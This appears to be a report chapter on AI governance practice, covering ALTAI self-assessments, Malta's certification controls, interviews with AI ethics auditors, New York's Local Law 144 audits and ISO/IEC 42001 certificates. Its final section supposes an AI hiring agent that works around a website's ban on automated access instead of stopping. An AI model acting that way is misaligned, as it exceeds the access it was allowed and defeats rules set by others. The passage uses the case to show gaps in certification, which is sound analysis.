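*Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Borg, Bronson and colleagues, 2021), a case report from Sweden, applied ALTAI to SMIRK, a research prototype that brakes automatically for pedestrians. A radar detects a likely collision less than four seconds away, and a neural network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. Two of the eight authors drafted the answers, two others revised them with ethics in mind, and four people from industry reviewed the result. The system was real, but its supplier, "Company X", was invented, so many answers describe what a conscientious company would do.

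The team set aside every question that assumes a conversation with the user, such as those about emotional attachment. It left accessibility and communication with drivers to the carmaker, which designs the dashboard. It considered society and the environment too broad for a supplier of one component. It dropped the question about redress for people harmed, reasoning that the driver remains responsible for the car.

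A brake doesn't need the questions on emotional attachment. Dropping the questions on redress is harder to defend, because the team's own hazard analysis found that the main danger was braking for a pedestrian who isn't there, which can cause a rear-end collision. People in the car behind might well want redress from someone other than the driver in front.

Most of the questions on human oversight did apply, and they raised practical design problems. SMIRK brakes without the driver's approval, and nobody can abort a decision that takes a fraction of a second. Borg and colleagues therefore stressed training for the developers who monitor the system. They also suggested a dashboard light to show when SMIRK is ready to intervene, so that drivers do not rely on it in conditions it cannot handle. Later versions were to learn from their mistakes. The system could recognise a missed pedestrian from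 the driver's braking, but the driver would have to report unnecessary braking, for instance with a button.

The fairness questions were less helpful to the team. ALTAI calls for a definition of fairness but includes none to choose from, so Company X defined it as the absence of "unwanted bias" that systematically favours privileged groups. As under the draft European standard on bias, the company decides which bias is unwanted.

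Borg and colleagues concluded that ALTAI was largely applicable and made three recommendations for a revision:

1. Write separate versions for the concept, development and operation of a system, because the current list often reads as if the product were finished.
2. Adapt the list to sectors such as cars, medicine and finance, with teams of ethicists and engineers.
3. Reorganise it, give every question a unique number and remove repetition. Most questions on accountability overlapped with those on safety or transparency.

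They also thought that existing safety and security certification would satisfy much of ALTAI. That is plausible for a brake, since carmakers have had detailed safety standards for years, but a supplier of CV-screening tools has no comparable rules.

### Researchers who screened themselves out

The Human Brain Project, a ten-year EU programme in neuroscience and computing, tried ALTAI on a larger scale. After an ethics review in January 2021, the project had to explain how its AI met the criteria for trustworthiness. Its ethics team turned ALTAI into an online survey and later analysed 115 responses.

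Of the 115 respondents, 40 worked with AI. The next question was whether their system was "significant", meaning that it interacted with people in a way that could affect them or society. Twenty-six answered no and skipped the remaining questions, leaving 14 to answer them. Many of the 26 were probably right, since much of the project was basic research. But the researchers themselves decided whether their work needed ethical scrutiny, and some were unsure whether it counted as AI.

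Four of the 14 thought their system could affect human agency or autonomy. One said the safeguard was that clinicians make the final decision, and another pointed to the agreement that users sign. Both answers pass responsibility to the user. Physicians also made the final decision in the experiments with faulty AI advice, and their diagnoses still got worse.

In other answers, researchers set problems aside. One researcher considered the system too far from a finished product to worry about accessibility. Another acknowledged that the data came from particular regions but denied that this raised any issue of discrimination. The ethics team saw a risk that people at the research stage would either try to imagine every possible consequence or dismiss all of them as speculation. ALTAI gives little guidance on how likely a consequence must be before it deserves attention.

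The survey departed from ALTAI's instructions in ways that may have weakened the answers. Individuals completed it alone instead of in multidisciplinary teams, and the ethics team had changed some of the questions. Still, managers of a large project under pressure to report will be tempted to do the same.

### Scores, advice and what teams did with them

ALTAI is also available as a web tool that charts the seven requirements and generates recommendations. *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies* (Rajamäki, Gioulekas and colleagues, 2023) reports on three pilot projects in healthcare for older people. The leader of each pilot completed the questionnaire, which includes rating each requirement from 0 ("non-existing") to 4 ("fully adequate"). The partners considered the tool reliable and easy to use.

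ALTAI's scores and recommendations did not match well. Technical robustness and safety scored worst overall, but two of the three pilots received no recommendations on it. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness attracted 43 recommendations, far more than any other requirement. This is weak evidence that fairness was the biggest problem, because the fairness section is one of the longest in ALTAI and so has more room to generate recommendations. The tool also gave advice that had little to do with the pilots' work, such as telling all three to enter competitions for AI that reduces environmental harm.

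Human oversight scored relatively low in other case reports. In *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0*, an industrial system scored lower on human agency and oversight than on most other requirements, but the assessment tool generated no recommendations for that requirement. *Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (2026) describes AgeX, which estimates a person's age from dental X-rays. AgeX scored lowest on human agency and oversight, and its developers responded by adding a disclaimer that affirms their respect for human autonomy. The disclaimer does not give dentists a new way to notice or correct a wrong estimate.

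*Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) describes the remaining case, software that shows radiologists and other specialists a prediction from an X-ray and an explanation of it. The team judged that the interface met ALTAI's requirement on human agency and oversight because it made clear that AI was in use. The team then measured the specialists' trust in the output, found that it was incomplete, and sent the system back for improvement. Low trust is not itself a failure of oversight, since a sceptical radiologist may oversee the system better. But the team discovered the problem by measuring users' trust, which the ALTAI answer had not required.

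More recently, Saad, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI is Not (Yet) Trustworthy-But It Could Be*, asked ten developers and data scientists which parts of ALTAI mattered to them. All ten worked on a European project that predicts the risk and progression of Parkinson's disease. Accuracy, privacy and reliability were among the highest-rated topics. Human oversight and avoiding bias came in the middle, effects on work and society near the bottom, and the environment last, with a rating of zero.

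The scale makes the low ratings look better than they were. Respondents rated each topic from 1 to 3, and the researchers multiplied the averages by 10/3, so the lowest possible score was 3.3. The score of 4.7 for effects on society therefore corresponds to 1.4 out of 3. Each topic's average also left out respondents who considered the topic unrelated to the project. If nine developers had thought a topic irrelevant and one had rated it 3, it would have scored 10.

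Saad and colleagues present the survey as an internal exercise and acknowledge that it included no patients, carers or clinicians. Their account of the project is more informative. Data protection law and ethics rules prevented or discouraged the team from collecting data on race, ethnicity and income, which limited its checks for bias. ALTAI includes both privacy and fairness but does not specify what to do when protecting privacy makes fairness harder to test. The team also added numerical checks at several stages of development, which the researchers attribute to practical needs rather than to instructions in ALTAI.

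### Malta's 63 controls

*A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Ellul, McCarthy and colleagues, 2021) describes a certification scheme that Malta designed for AI systems. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority, a state regulator, certifies systems against principles such as human autonomy, fairness, prevention of harm and explicability, which the scheme ties to 63 controls. Unlike ALTAI, which lets a team drop a question without explanation, the scheme requires applicants to justify treating a control as inapplicable. They do this in a "blueprint", the document that sets out what the system does and how it works.

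An independent auditor approved by the authority then compares the software's code with the blueprint. The certificate needs renewal every two years, and any material change to the system triggers another audit. The scheme also requires three safeguards for the system in operation:

- A **harness** monitors inputs and outputs and handles any that fall outside declared limits. An applicant that considers a harness inapplicable has to justify this and propose another way to contain the system.
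- A **forensic node** records inputs, outputs and any data that could help explain them, in real time.
- A **technical administrator**, an outside service provider, must be able to intervene when an authority or the law requires it.

For a CV-screening tool, the harness might raise an alarm if the tool rejected every applicant over 50 in a day. The forensic node would hold the scores, and the administrator could stop the tool and restore last month's version. This assigns part of human oversight to a named role with the power to intervene, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 only recommends oversight in its guidance. However, the administrator acts only in emergencies and does not review individual rejections.

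If a certified system behaves differently from the English description in its blueprint, the description prevails in law. For example, a supplier that promised human review of every rejection could not use the code's actual behaviour as a defence.

Ellul and colleagues include the authority's chairperson, its first chief executive and its chief regulatory officer, along with two staff of the accountancy firm KPMG. Their paper is an insiders' account of how the regime was designed and does not provide evidence of its effects. The scheme is voluntary unless another regulator makes it compulsory. Malta's financial regulator requires the authority's audits for cryptocurrency businesses, and the health authority required one for the national COVID-19 tracing app. A supplier of CV tools would have no such obligation and would apply only if a certificate helped it to sell.

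### What auditors examine

*The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez, 2024) is the fullest interview study. Between April and August 2022, the researchers interviewed 34 auditors and audit coordinators from 23 private organisations in seven countries. The audits focused on bias, privacy and explainability, and largely excluded other principles and the systems' wider social setting.

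Audits take this direction for several reasons. Companies mostly wanted audits because they expected regulation or feared for their reputation, and these motives also influenced the scope they agreed with the auditor. Auditors spent most of their time with technical and governance staff, and only a few sought out members of the public. Auditors can also test a model's output for bias statistically, but it is harder to learn from the output alone whether a recruiter has the time and confidence to disagree with a score.

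Even the popular topics were difficult to audit. An internal auditor in Canada had planned to define fairness, measure it and classify systems as fair or unfair, but gave up after reading about the subject. Other auditors ran the tests and left the client to decide which threshold or model to use. Clients often had no inventory of their models and could not find the people who had made the original trade-offs. One reason, Verma and colleagues suggest, is that developers move quickly between projects and so often regard documentation as optional and time-consuming.

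Few auditors had a clear way to measure whether an audit had succeeded, and some had never considered the question. They wrote reports almost entirely for the client's own use. Some also fixed problems in what they audited. One external auditor was pleased to have removed 20 features from a client's model and reduced its disparate impact, meaning the gap in outcomes between groups. The applicants probably benefited, but an auditor who has rebuilt a model can no longer judge it independently. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 bars certification auditors from even recommending specific solutions.

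Schiff and colleagues regard this as an early stage of the profession and credit auditors with turning vague rules into workable methods. Their interviews also predate the adoption of the AI Act, which separately requires human oversight. If clients want audits mainly because of regulation, more audits could cover oversight once that requirement applies.

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey from about the same time, gives a broader but less detailed picture. It identified 438 people in or around AI auditing and received 152 responses, 56 of them from people who had taken part in an audit. It also drew on interviews with ten leaders in the field. Its recommendations include telling people when an algorithm helps to decide about them, publishing key audit findings, and involving those most likely to suffer harm. Schiff and colleagues found little external reporting or public involvement,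 so practice fell short of these recommendations.

The survey defines a third-party auditor as someone with no contract with the audited company, which is stricter than the usual definition in certification. It gives two examples from recruitment to show why this matters. Outside researchers examined the code of pymetrics, a company that sells candidate-screening software, and tested it on deliberately biased data. Other academics objected when pymetrics marketed the study as a third-party audit, because the company had funded it and several employees were co-authors. HireVue, another screening company, drew criticism for misrepresenting the results of its audit and requiring the report's readers to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

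Commercial auditors also have reason to avoid the language of values. In the interview *5 Qs for Emre Kazim, COO and Co-Founder of Holistic AI* (Center for Data Innovation, 2022), Kazim says his auditing company moved away from the word "ethics" because it was "too contentious". It preferred terms businesses already understood, such as "trustworthy AI", "auditing" and "risk management". These terms probably make audits easier to sell, but they do not remove disagreement about values. Someone still has to choose between equal error rates and equal selection rates, and a client may not notice the choice if the auditor presents it as routine risk management.

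Eticas, a firm that has audited risk scores, chatbots and facial recognition, sorts the risks it looks for into categories in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026). The firm says this structure came out of its auditing work, and acknowledges that the best-developed categories are those that repeated audits "forced us to make testable". An auditor who relies on such a list will have good tests for the problems that past clients brought, but fewer for other problems.

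Auditors and developers share only some priorities. Both rank privacy high and effects on society low. The developers on the Parkinson's project put accuracy and reliability first and bias in the middle, while the auditors put bias near the top, probably because regulators and the press do too. The developers' checklists include human oversight, but the auditors interviewed in 2022 did not count it among their main subjects.

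### New York's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 makes one of the auditors' favourite subjects compulsory. The city passed the law in 2021 and began to enforce it in July 2023. It applies to "automated employment decision tools", which include software that scores or ranks applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if:

- an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year;
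- the employer has published a summary of the results on its website;
- the employer notifies candidates who live in the city at least ten business days in advance.

The audit must report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. These ratios compare each group's selection rate with that of the most selected group. For a tool that scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

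The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. The table shows the minimum audit applied to the invented CV-screening tool from earlier sections.

| Fact about the tool | What the required audit would report |
|---|---|
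| A recruiter confirmed 300 rejections after opening 12 CVs. | Nothing |
| The employer did not tell applicants that software would score them. | Nothing, though this breaches the separate duty to notify |
| The tool selected 30% of younger and 24% of older applicants. | Nothing, because age is not a required category |
| The tool makes more mistakes with scanned CVs. | Nothing, unless the mistakes change the ratios for sex or ethnicity |

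An auditor may examine more than the minimum, but the employer has no legal reason to pay for it.

Human oversight does affect whether the law applies. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer can therefore argue that its recruiters make the decisions and that it needs no audit. It could make that argument even about the recruiter who opened 12 of 300 CVs, and the required audit would not check whether it was true.

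This freedom makes compliance hard to measure. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The investigators found published audits for 18 (4.6%) and notices to candidates for 13 (3.3%). The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may have used no such tool and others may have decided that theirs was exempt. An outsider cannot tell these cases from a violation, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

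Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, the threshold in the American rule of thumb. Employers with bad results have a motive to keep them off their websites, so the published figures may be misleading. For example, if 50 of 100 tools have ratios above 0.8, and employers publish one in five of the good results but only one in fifty of the bad ones, the public sees ten good audits and one bad one. About 91% of the published audits would then show ratios above 0.8, even though only half of the tools have them.

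Auditors reported similar problems in *Auditing Work* (2024), for which Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with the law. They concluded that lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so far that most companies considered theirs exempt. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and tool vendors, and they disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Groves and colleagues also criticised the law's reliance on publicity, since an employer can publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool.

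Enforcement did little to make up for this. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city department responsible for enforcement. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two between July 2023 and June 2025. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, three quarters of the calls never reached the department. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

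Complaints are a poor basis for enforcing this law. Applicants usually learn about the tool from the employer's notice, so if the employer sends none, they probably won't know to complain. The department would have to look for violations itself, as the Comptroller's auditors did.

Most of the failures in New York occurred because employers decided for themselves whether the law covered them, and the city rarely checked. A law that simply required hiring tools to be "fair" would have had the same weaknesses if its scope and enforcement had been the same. Critics of numerical checks can point out that the impact ratio leaves out a lot, including age, oversight and accuracy. But where an employer published the ratio, anyone could read it and compare it with others, which was an advantage over the private reports that Schiff and colleagues describe.

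### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, and several large technology companies have sought it. In November 2024, Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, announced a certificate covering four of its AI services. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced its own in January 2025. Certificates normally last three years, with annual checks.

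The certificate attests that an organisation's management system met the standard's requirements within a stated scope, so a buyer should read the scope first. A certificate for four cloud services does not cover a CV-screening tool that another company builds on them. Even for a service within the scope, the auditor does not have to measure how it treats people.

A hypothetical case shows what such an audit can leave untested. Suppose a certified company sells a CV-screening tool with an AI agent that looks up applicants' work history online. During a trial, the agent reaches a website that bars automated access and works around the block instead of stopping. The company then suspends the agent's internet access in all further trials.

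ISO/IEC 42001 contains no test of whether an AI system stops when it meets a restriction, so such an incident would not show that the certification had failed. An auditor would ask whether the company had assessed such risks, monitored its controls, and looked for the cause of a failure and corrected it. The auditor could count suspending internet access in the company's favour. To find out whether the agent respects restrictions once it is back online, someone would have to give it tasks that it can finish only by breaking a rule and count how often it breaks one.
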